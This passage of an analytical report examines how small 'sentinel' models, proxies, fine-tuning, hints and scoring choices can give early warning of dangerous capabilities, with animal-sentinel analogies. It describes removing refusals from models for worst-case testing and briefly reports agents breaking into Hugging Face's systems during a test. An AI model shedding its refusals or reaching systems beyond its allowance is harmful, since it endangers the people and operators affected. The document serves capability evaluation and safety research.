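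The loss was also uneven. A single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's lost performance at predicting viral sequences, so an average score is a poor guide to any particular virus. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. An alarm about a filtered open-weight model that is based on an unfiltered sentinel may therefore be false on the day of release but become correct a week later, once somebody has retrained the model.

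Even a complete list of the training text may not be enough to tell whether two models match. Glarou and Jaggi trained pairs of models on the same filtered text, but periodically adjusted one model in each pair to make it worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the adjusted model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the adjusted model needed only three times as many. A tester therefore has to ask whether the developer trained a model to do worse on a subject, as well as whether it removed the subject from the training text.

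All these experiments used stand-ins for dangerous abilities, partly because more direct tests don't give meaningful results on small models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of another way to remove knowledge, notes that its models of 64 million and 254 million parameters were too small for meaningful results on WMDP. Rathi and Radford likewise got no useful signal on question-and-answer tests from models below their largest size. The results may also apply less to cybersecurity. A developer can remove much of the training data about dangerous viruses, but skill at exploiting software probably depends heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer of a coding model would remove.

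Outsiders can seldom make these checks. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked. If a regulator compares two companies' models on hazardous biology, the results may differ because the companies filtered their data differently, and the regulator may not know it.

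### Bringing the target's inputs to the sentinel

Infections may not spread readily between closed cages, so a sentinel mouse in its own cage could stay healthy during an outbreak a few centimetres away. People who keep laboratory animals can address this by deliberately exposing sentinels to material from the other cages. *Twenty years of health monitoring in a conventional neuroscience animal facility* (Peluso, Bonsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each rack has one sentinel cage, at the bottom. Whenever staff change the cages, they collect soiled bedding from the others on the rack, mix it, and add it to the sentinel cage in an amount equal to about 10% of the bedding volume. Unlike the other cages, the sentinel cage has no filter on its lid. The sentinels live this way for at least three months before a laboratory tests them.

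The counterpart in AI is to train a small model on the target's data mixture, with the same sources, proportions and filters. Developers already train small *proxy models* before an expensive training run, though they do it to see which of several candidate mixtures works best. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) lists six published methods that use small models to choose data for larger ones.

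Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how far developers can trust such experiments. They trained 1,050 models on 25 data mixtures, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. When they compared two mixtures at 150 million parameters, the better one was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the computing. At that rate, comparisons at the smaller size would give the wrong answer for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs. Fitting a curve through the results at several sizes predicted the better mixture no more accurately.

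The reliability of the predictions depended heavily on the test. Two programming tests were too hard for the small models, but when the researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, the predictions were right for about 80% of comparisons. Results on two mathematics tests remained close to unpredictable whichever measure the researchers used. On a test of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves gave useful predictions. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) later went further with reasoning, presenting a method that uses a 1-billion-parameter proxy to predict how models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters will do in mathematics, science and coding.

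Proxies can also be too small. In *Olmix* (2026), models with 30 million parameters ranked data mixtures much as models with 1 billion did (rank correlation 0.896). With 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73, which the researchers considered unreliable.

Matching the data is of little use if the training settings distort the comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of one data collection on a small model. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training, reversed which version looked better. They then ranked 23 data mixtures. At a commonly used learning rate, the small model's ranking differed greatly from that of a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings the researchers had tuned for each mixture. At a very low learning rate, the correlation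 between the two rankings rose above 0.95. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports that one group accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model using a thousandth of the computing, but that proxies for choosing data can fail when other training settings change.

A small model may also learn from the same data in a different order or at a different pace. *RegMix-D* (2026) tested schedules that change the data mixture during training. Those that took the large model's progress into account gave better results than those planned entirely from small models. This suggests using the small sentinel model to plan, then checking the target model's own checkpoints during training.

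Most of these studies compare two data mixtures to find the better one. A safety tester usually needs to know whether a particular model will cross a threshold, which a correct ranking does not show. Proxies are better suited to narrower warnings, such as whether a proposed new source of data would improve a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. A developer could test this by training two small models, one with the source and one without it. If the source improves the small model's knowledge, the developer should expect a larger effect in the target, since the effects of filtering grew with model size. If there is no improvement, the small models may have been too weak to benefit from the source.

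Even when both models are trained on the same mixture, a proxy trained on fewer tokens also gets less hazardous text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns a hazardous subject. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens, as those in *Olmix* were, gets 30,000 such tokens, while a target trained on 10 trillion gets 100 million, over 3,000 times as many. A fact that appears in only a few documents may be missing from the proxy's data. A tester can compensate by adding hazardous text to the sentinel's mixture, but then has to allow for the higher proportion when interpreting an alarm.

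Soiled bedding has similar weaknesses. Peluso and colleagues report that its sensitivity varies with the pathogen and that it can detect infections late. Some facilities now test dust from the exhaust air, or the bedding itself, instead of using sentinel animals. Peluso and colleagues cite research that found these methods to be as sensitive as the animals or up to 20% more so. A developer can similarly search the training data directly. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering process used less than 1% of the computing used for training, and a developer could use the same kind of search to count hazardous documents without removing them. The count would measure exposure before training began, but not what a model of a given size would learn from the documents.

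### When one model's evaluation may stand for another's

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses how alike two models must be before a developer can rely on tests of one to judge the other. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under the chapter's rules, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", judging each kind of risk separately.

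The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, so a model can serve as a reference without a full assessment. The developer also needs enough insight into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, this insight is presumed for the developer's own models, and for other models only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

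The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm. Second, the model's scores on short tests of general ability and of the specific risk must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also exempts the model's developer from publishing a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

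The code therefore permits inference from a model only to others that are equally or less capable. A developer could use the rule for a cheaper version of its flagship model, but not for a successor that scores ten points higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a comparison in the permitted direction, though outside the EU's procedure. It compares CWM, an open model for programming, with three other open models. CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio, and the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%.

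A developer that relied on a sentinel's lack of warning would be reasoning in the opposite direction, from a weaker model that failed a capability test to a stronger, untested one. The code has no exemption for that. It does require developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, and a sentinel's results could inform that estimate. Those results could not replace the full assessment of the target model before it goes on the market.

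The conditions depend mainly on scores and known differences. The code gives examples of characteristics a developer should know about a reference model, and training data is not among them. That is reasonable when both models exist, because tests can reveal many effects of different data. When the target does not exist yet, its developer can mainly compare the planned inputs. The code is stricter about tools. In comparisons, it treats each version of a model as a separate model, and a change of tools makes a new version. The full evaluations must also match the tools the developer expects people to use with the model.

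Where information is missing, the code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a chapter of the 1991 report on animal sentinels, describes a similar practice in toxicology, where safety factors allow for unknown differences between animals and people in exposure and sensitivity. A margin of a few points can cover measurement error but not an unknown filter, which may remove an ability while barely changing general scores. Before running the test, a developer should therefore find out whether the sentinel and the target had the same filter.

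## Making a weaker model more sensitive, and handling it safely

A small model used as a sentinel normally gains an ability later than the large target model, even when both are trained on the same text. A canary, by contrast, collapses before a miner breathing the same air. A tester who wants early warning therefore has to make the small model more sensitive. The most direct way is to train it in the hazardous field, which also makes it more dangerous to keep.

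### Why a small model responds late

Developers track pretraining by a model's *loss*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word. After training on the same amount of text, a larger model generally has a lower loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size. A small model therefore gains an ability only when its loss falls to the level at which the larger model gained it, which takes more training and may never happen.

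Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this order directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied the open Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned to do this at the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before the ability appeared recovered most of it.

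The models were tiny and the tasks simple, but chance matters for any sentinel. Suppose a small model has a 40% chance of gaining an ability in each training run. A tester with a model from only one run would have a 60% chance of missing the ability. With models from three independent runs, that chance falls to 22%, and with five it falls to 8%.

On some tasks, small models do as well as large ones, or better. Lourie and colleagues mention tasks on which scores fall as models grow, and others on which they fall and then rise. They also cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on some knowledge-intensive tasks did not improve with size as expected. On a mathematics test in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, small models' scores trended in the wrong direction.

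None of these exceptions makes a small model a good canary. If size makes no difference, the small model gains the ability at about the same point in training as the large one, and any lead time comes from training it first. If small models do better, an alarm from one may well be false, because the target may lack the ability. If scores fall and then rise with size, a medium-sized sentinel may fail a test that the target would pass. Testers need to test several sizes to recognise these patterns.

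### Removing refusals and adding tools

The simplest way to make a model more sensitive is to remove whatever keeps it from showing an ability it already has. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure on a capability test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored above the experts, who got about 20%.

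Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test a version of each model without refusals as well as the released one, because users may find ways around the refusals and thieves may steal a version without them. They found that companies seldom reported both results, and used terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them. If a developer compares a sentinel that sometimes refuses with a target that never does, part of the difference in scores will come from the refusals rather than from a difference in ability.

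Tools help only if they supply something the model lacks and can use. Web browsing accounted for part of gpt-oss's gains in biology. In cybersecurity, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

### Predicting take-off by fine-tuning

Removing refusals and adding tools cannot help much if the model is too weak for the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a model can still help predict when stronger ones will succeed. They used four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Their main models were checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

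For each test they plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the weaker checkpoints scored at about the level of chance, and accuracy began to rise once the loss fell below a certain point. The researchers described this shape with the formula

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the loss, *B* is the score before take-off, *E* is the loss at which take-off occurs and *A* is the steepness of the rise.

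They then fine-tuned the checkpoints on examples of each task. The curve kept its shape, but take-off came at a higher loss, so weaker models now scored above chance. At a given loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes. It grew with the amount of fine-tuning data, following the law

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants fitted to the results. To predict when models would take off without fine-tuning, the researchers set *D* to the handful of examples in the prompt.

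Suppose, as an invented example, that take-off comes at a loss of 2.20 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, 2.10 after 1,000 and 2.02 after 250. With logarithms to base 10, these points fit the law with *k* = 0.025, *a* = 2 and *C* = 1.876. For a prompt with five examples, the law predicts take-off at a loss of 1.89. If the best model so far has a loss of 1.95, it will still fail the test, but the developer knows that its successor's loss has to be roughly 0.06 lower to pass.

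Snell and colleagues fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, almost all of which had not yet reached take-off, and checked the predictions against the larger models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss at take-off. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could predict take-off. On MMLU, they could do so from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for the first model to reach it. The full results were as follows.

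| Test | Furthest successful prediction, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times ahead |

The GSM8K figure is slightly overstated, because a later prediction using more of the checkpoints narrowly failed. Anthropic's policy once required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so even the best of these predictions would have covered only about one such increase.

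The researchers also tried a harder set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved only 0.04% of them at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.16% at 70 billion. Fine-tuning again made take-off possible for these models. The law predicted that, without fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model would take off at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

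Take-off normally comes well before expert performance, so a correct prediction of it gives safety testers more warning before a model reaches a high threshold than the compute figures suggest. But the method does not show how fast the ability will grow after take-off. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that the law may not hold for distilled models or new architectures.

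### Giving hints in place of training

Later work has extended the range of such predictions by making the test easier without changing the model. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some of the words hidden. They also let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. They tested Delphi, a series of open models trained on a single data recipe with computing budgets that vary more than 30,000-fold. On GSM8K, models below about a tenth of the largest budget scored close to zero without help. When shown half the words of the solution, all but the very smallest scored above 7%.

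Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and help could substitute for scale. Above a minimum score, the fitted law depends on the sum

*b* × *S* + *c* × *H*,

where *S* is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, *H* is the level of help, and *b* and *c* are constants. One unit of help is therefore worth *c*/*b* units of *S*. If *c* were three times *b*, full help would let a model score as well as one trained with 1,000 times the computing power and no help. Having fitted the law, the researchers set *H* to zero to predict unaided scores.

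With the stronger model's help, the researchers predicted the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. An ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. The result depended on repeated training runs. The average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several runs, but 10.2 points when they used a single run for most of the training budgets. Delphi was also the only model family in the study designed for this kind of forecasting, and the researchers did not try the method on dangerous capabilities.

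Testers can also give a model part of a solution as a hint. An early checkpoint may know a good deal about programming but be unable to operate the tools a programming agent needs. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took stronger agents' successful software repairs and reran the tests after each code change to find the step at which the repair first worked. They then gave ten base models (models with pretraining but little or no later training) everything up to that step and asked for the next one. When each model had 16 tries, the models' ranking on this test agreed almost perfectly with the ranking of their finished versions on whole tasks (rank correlation 0.988).

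An easier test has to measure the right skill. Scores on HumanEval, which asks for short, self-contained programs, had a correlation of −0.394 with the finished models' performance, so a tester using it would have tended to rank the models backwards. Yu and colleagues took their partial solutions from stronger models. If the aim is to warn about an ability no model yet has, human experts would have to write the solutions instead. In many cybersecurity exercises, the designer could do this, because they planted the flaw and already know how to exploit it.

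### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. They assumed a skilled adversary with millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could train an existing model further but not build a comparable one from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained separate versions in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning with suitable tools. They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields.

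In biology, training raised scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, its average was similar to o3's. In cybersecurity, training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, every model failed unless it received hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

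METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what score would have led to a High classification.

The difference between the two fields suggests that special training does not make a model equally sensitive in every field. The original model never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. This fits Snell and colleagues' doubts about agents. A tester who trains a small model on cybersecurity exercises and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about whether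 a better agent would succeed.

### Is a specially trained model a different species?

Training a weaker model in biology or hacking may make it too different from the target model for its warnings to be good evidence about the target. In toxicology, Foguth and colleagues similarly point out that a sentinel's physiology should resemble the human physiology under study, or that investigators should at least allow for the differences. But unusual physiology can also be useful. Whales are good sentinels for fat-soluble chemicals because they have so much blubber.

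The objection carries less weight if outsiders will be able to train the target themselves. OpenAI's trained copies of gpt-oss resembled what an adversary might make from the released model, so the extra training was part of the danger under study. For a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, the alarm's value depends on what the training did. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at what it could already do from training that extends what it can do. A better score alone does not show which has happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats this distinction as essential to evaluating capabilities.

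If the training only brought out an ability the sentinel already had, a larger model with the same pretraining probably has it too. If the training taught the ability, the alarm is mainly evidence about the training examples, and the larger model may be harmless until someone trains it on the same examples.

A tester can try to tell these cases apart by giving the same training to a much weaker checkpoint. If that checkpoint also passes the test, the examples probably supplied most of the ability. Training a copy on harmless examples in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format. Part of a gain can be trivial. Snell and colleagues note that a model could score 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

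Snell and colleagues' law is a better answer to the objection than any single alarm, because they used the specially trained models to estimate what happens with almost no special training. Toxicologists similarly give animals several high doses and extrapolate to the low doses people receive. The extrapolation can be wrong, but the researchers could check theirs against larger models.

Fine-tuning does not remove the reversed order, however. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The number of points that fine-tuning added to the score grew with model size, from 8 to 21. A fine-tuned small model can outperform a large one that has not been fine-tuned, but giving both the same fine-tuning will probably widen the large model's lead. If an adversary may fine-tune the target, the tester should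 assume that the target will do better than the fine-tuned sentinel.

### Price, access and repeatability

Much of the case for using a weak model as a sentinel is that it costs less to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, if it uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens. Twenty attempts would cost $60,000 to $100,000, compared with $2,000 for a small model priced at $1 per million tokens. Hints can lower the cost further by reducing the number of attempts needed. In trials on competition mathematics and expert-level academic questions, which the models almost always failed without help, one attempt per question with hints ranked the models about as well as five or six attempts without them.

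Training a small model well can take many runs. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million parameters in under an hour each on a single processor, but had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate trend. With 4 or 16 combinations, no trend was visible. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a tester tries 16 combinations at random, the chance that none comes close is about 27% for the smaller model and 0.5% for the larger. A small sentinel may therefore fail a test because it was trained with poor settings.

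The methods also differ in the access they require and in what they leave behind.

| Method | What the tester needs | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | The model's parameters, or a version without refusals from the developer | A model that complies with harmful requests |
| Better tools and prompts | Ordinary access | Tools and prompts that may also help a stronger model |
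| Hints and subtasks | Worked solutions, and for some methods the probabilities the model gives to each word | The solutions |
| Training in the field | The parameters or a fine-tuning service, and suitable examples | A more capable model, and examples that could train a stronger one |

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested finished models with their safeguards in place. Outsiders who want to remove refusals or train a sentinel will therefore often have to use an open-weight model, even though its inputs are unknown.

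A saved model is easier to reuse than a sentinel animal. Health authorities need sentinel chickens that have never been exposed to the virus, because a bird that already has antibodies cannot signal a new infection. Similarly, a model that has trained on a test's questions is no longer suitable for that test, which is why Wallace and colleagues left out their trained model's scores on two sets of exercises. But a tester can go back to a copy of the model saved before the training.

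### Keeping the sentinel from doing harm

An ideal sentinel should be safe for its handlers and should not help the disease to spread, according to *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* (Bowser and Anderson, 2018). To test chickens as sentinels for West Nile virus, Langevin, Bunning and colleagues infected 21 hens by needle or mosquito bite (*Experimental infection of chickens as candidate sentinels for West Nile virus*, 2001). All 21 developed antibodies and none fell ill. The hens infected by mosquitoes had too little virus in their blood to keep it circulating among the main mosquito species. One of 16 healthy cage mates caught the virus directly, and the researchers recommended gloves and masks for handlers. A safe sentinel may still respond too late to give early warning. In some parts of the United States, chickens developed antibodies only after people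 had fallen ill, according to *Searching for the proverbial needle in a haystack*, a review of how health authorities track mosquito-borne viruses.

Sentinel chickens are safe to use because they carry little virus, yet a laboratory can detect their antibodies. Giving a model hints is the closest equivalent in AI. A model that succeeds only when shown half the solution produces a measurable response, but its parameters are no more dangerous than before. The testers mainly have to protect the solutions. Training the model in the hazardous field does make it more dangerous, because the response being measured is the new ability itself.

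A specially trained model could break both parts of the veterinary rule. It could do harm during a test, as a model without that training already has. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after they had finished. A specially trained model could also spread, because anyone who steals the parameters can copy them without limit. Bowen and colleagues warn that versions without safeguards are prime targets for theft. Wallace and colleagues did not release their trained models and described their methods only in outline.

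The training examples need as much protection as the model. A thief might have little use for a weak sentinel, but could use the examples to train a stronger model, which would probably learn more from them than the sentinel did. A developer should therefore try hints and harmless stand-ins first, and train a sentinel in the hazardous field only if they give no usable signal. The developer should keep any such model and its examples on isolated systems, and delete the model after getting the results, as long as it can be retrained if a test needs repeating.

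The hazard also depends on how capable the sentinel becomes. If the trained model is still weaker than models anyone can download, stealing it would add little to what a criminal can already do. Wallace and colleagues used a similar comparison to judge the release of gpt-oss, but cautioned that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps. Snell and colleagues' method makes it easier to stay below that level, because models need to score only slightly above chance, and the most useful training sets often had a few hundred examples.

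## Choosing a response to measure and the number of attempts

Testers need a response they can see early, however sensitive the sentinel is. In the weaker of the Bureau of Mines' gas mixtures, the canary showed distress 15 minutes before it fell from its perch, and a miner who waited for the fall would have lost that warning time. Testers make the same mistake if they score a model only on whether it completes a whole cyberattack. The score stays at or near zero while the model learns most of the steps, and rises only when the ability is nearly complete.

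### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A tester with only the smallest model would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

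People can also misjudge why a score is flat. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused many of these jumps. They examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of these involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest.

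Their explanation for exact matching is arithmetic. If a model gets each of a task's *L* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^*L*. For a ten-step task, this gives the following results.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
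| 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |

As the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70%, the average number of steps it completes before failing more than doubles. But a tester who makes 20 attempts at the whole task will probably still see no successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. Some of the earlier scores of zero had therefore come from tests with too few questions. A test with 100 questions is unlikely to detect a success rate of one in 1,000.

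Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that larger models assigned more probability to the correct answers even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They also could not use the rising probabilities to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

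Later work supports part of each position. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens can make a curve smooth without measuring the ability. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. They cite an experiment in which models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters still showed jumps when the researchers used continuous scores. But they also cite a study of several thousand models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests.

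Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored near zero because the model had not learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model three times as large scored about 25% or higher in every run. The small model's runs still fell into separate groups when the researchers used a continuous score. In a simpler experiment with addition, the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped.

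A jump can therefore be real in one model even though the chance of getting such a model changes smoothly. This is another reason to train a sentinel several times, since the share of successful runs may start to rise while most runs still fail.

Finer scoring will not always help. In the experiments with small Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct next token, about as fine a measure as a tester can get. That probability stayed very small until the ability appeared, then jumped between two consecutive saved checkpoints. Finer scores seem to give the most warning when an ability depends on many steps that improve separately, and may give none when it depends on one thing the model has not yet learned.

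### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are popular because a computer can mark them cheaply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why scores on these tests are hard to predict, using five families of models and twelve well-known tests. To mark a question, the computer takes the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next, and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. It counts the answer as correct if the correct option has the largest share.

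The result on a question therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a share of 0.4 may pass or fail depending on how it divides the other 0.6. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same question.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
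| Small | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Fail |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Large | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Fail |

The correct option's share of the probability rises steadily, but the result goes from fail to pass and back to fail. The large model has learned to give little probability to two wrong options and has moved most of their share to the third, perhaps because that option is a common misconception.

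Even the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options can fall while the model improves. Suppose a model gives 4% of its total probability to the correct option and 6% to the three wrong ones, with the rest on other text. The correct option's share is 40%. A larger model that gives 8% to the correct option and 24% to the wrong ones is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, but the share drops to 25%.

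Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each stage of scoring reduces predictability. On a test of school science, about 90% of the questions showed a strong correlation (above 0.75) between a model's training compute and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Only about 40% showed a correlation that strong once the researchers restricted the probabilities to the listed options, and converting them to passes and fails weakened the relationship further. The resulting prediction errors do not average out over many questions.

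The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did not restore the lost predictability, although switching to it had removed apparent jumps in the 2023 paper. It seems that a score can rise smoothly across a family of models and still be hard to predict from compute on individual questions.

Guessing adds noise to multiple-choice scores. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points on a 100-question test. Detecting a one-point improvement at two standard errors would take about 7,500 questions. When guesses almost never succeed, as when a model has to write a working program, even a single success is informative.

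A multiple-choice score also measures only part of a dangerous capability. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. They treat the multiple-choice score as an upper limit on what a model could recall unaided in an open-ended answer. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, but when models complied with harmful requests, the severity of their answers varied by no more than 8.6 points out of 100. A rising knowledge score may therefore be an early warning sign, but it is weak evidence that a model's answers have become more useful to an attacker.

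### Finer responses and what they miss

The alternative that requires the least computation is to measure the probability a model assigns to a known correct answer, without comparing that answer with wrong ones. This takes one pass through the model and can reveal progress long before the model would produce the answer itself. In *DataDecide*, it made programming tests informative for models too small to pass them. The tester needs a correct answer and access to the model's probabilities. The measure gives no credit for any other correct answer, even one that gives the same information in a different order, so it is unsuitable for an agent that could reach its goal through many different sequences of actions.

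A success rate over many attempts counts every correct answer that the tester can recognise. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model attempt a problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. Two successes in 40,000 attempts, for example, would give an estimated rate of 0.005%. They found that small models that seemed to fail completely had success rates of around one in 100,000, and that these rates rose consistently with model size. On some tasks the rise accelerated, so a very low rate does not mean that a high one is far off.

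Rare successes are easy to confuse with marking errors. In one of their tests, Hu and colleagues asked models to name a film from a row of emojis. They removed films whose titles were common words, such as "it", because a model could produce those by accident. If an automatic checker wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000, there is a 45% chance of at least one false success in 600 failed attempts. A tester who finds only one or two successes should therefore inspect each of them.

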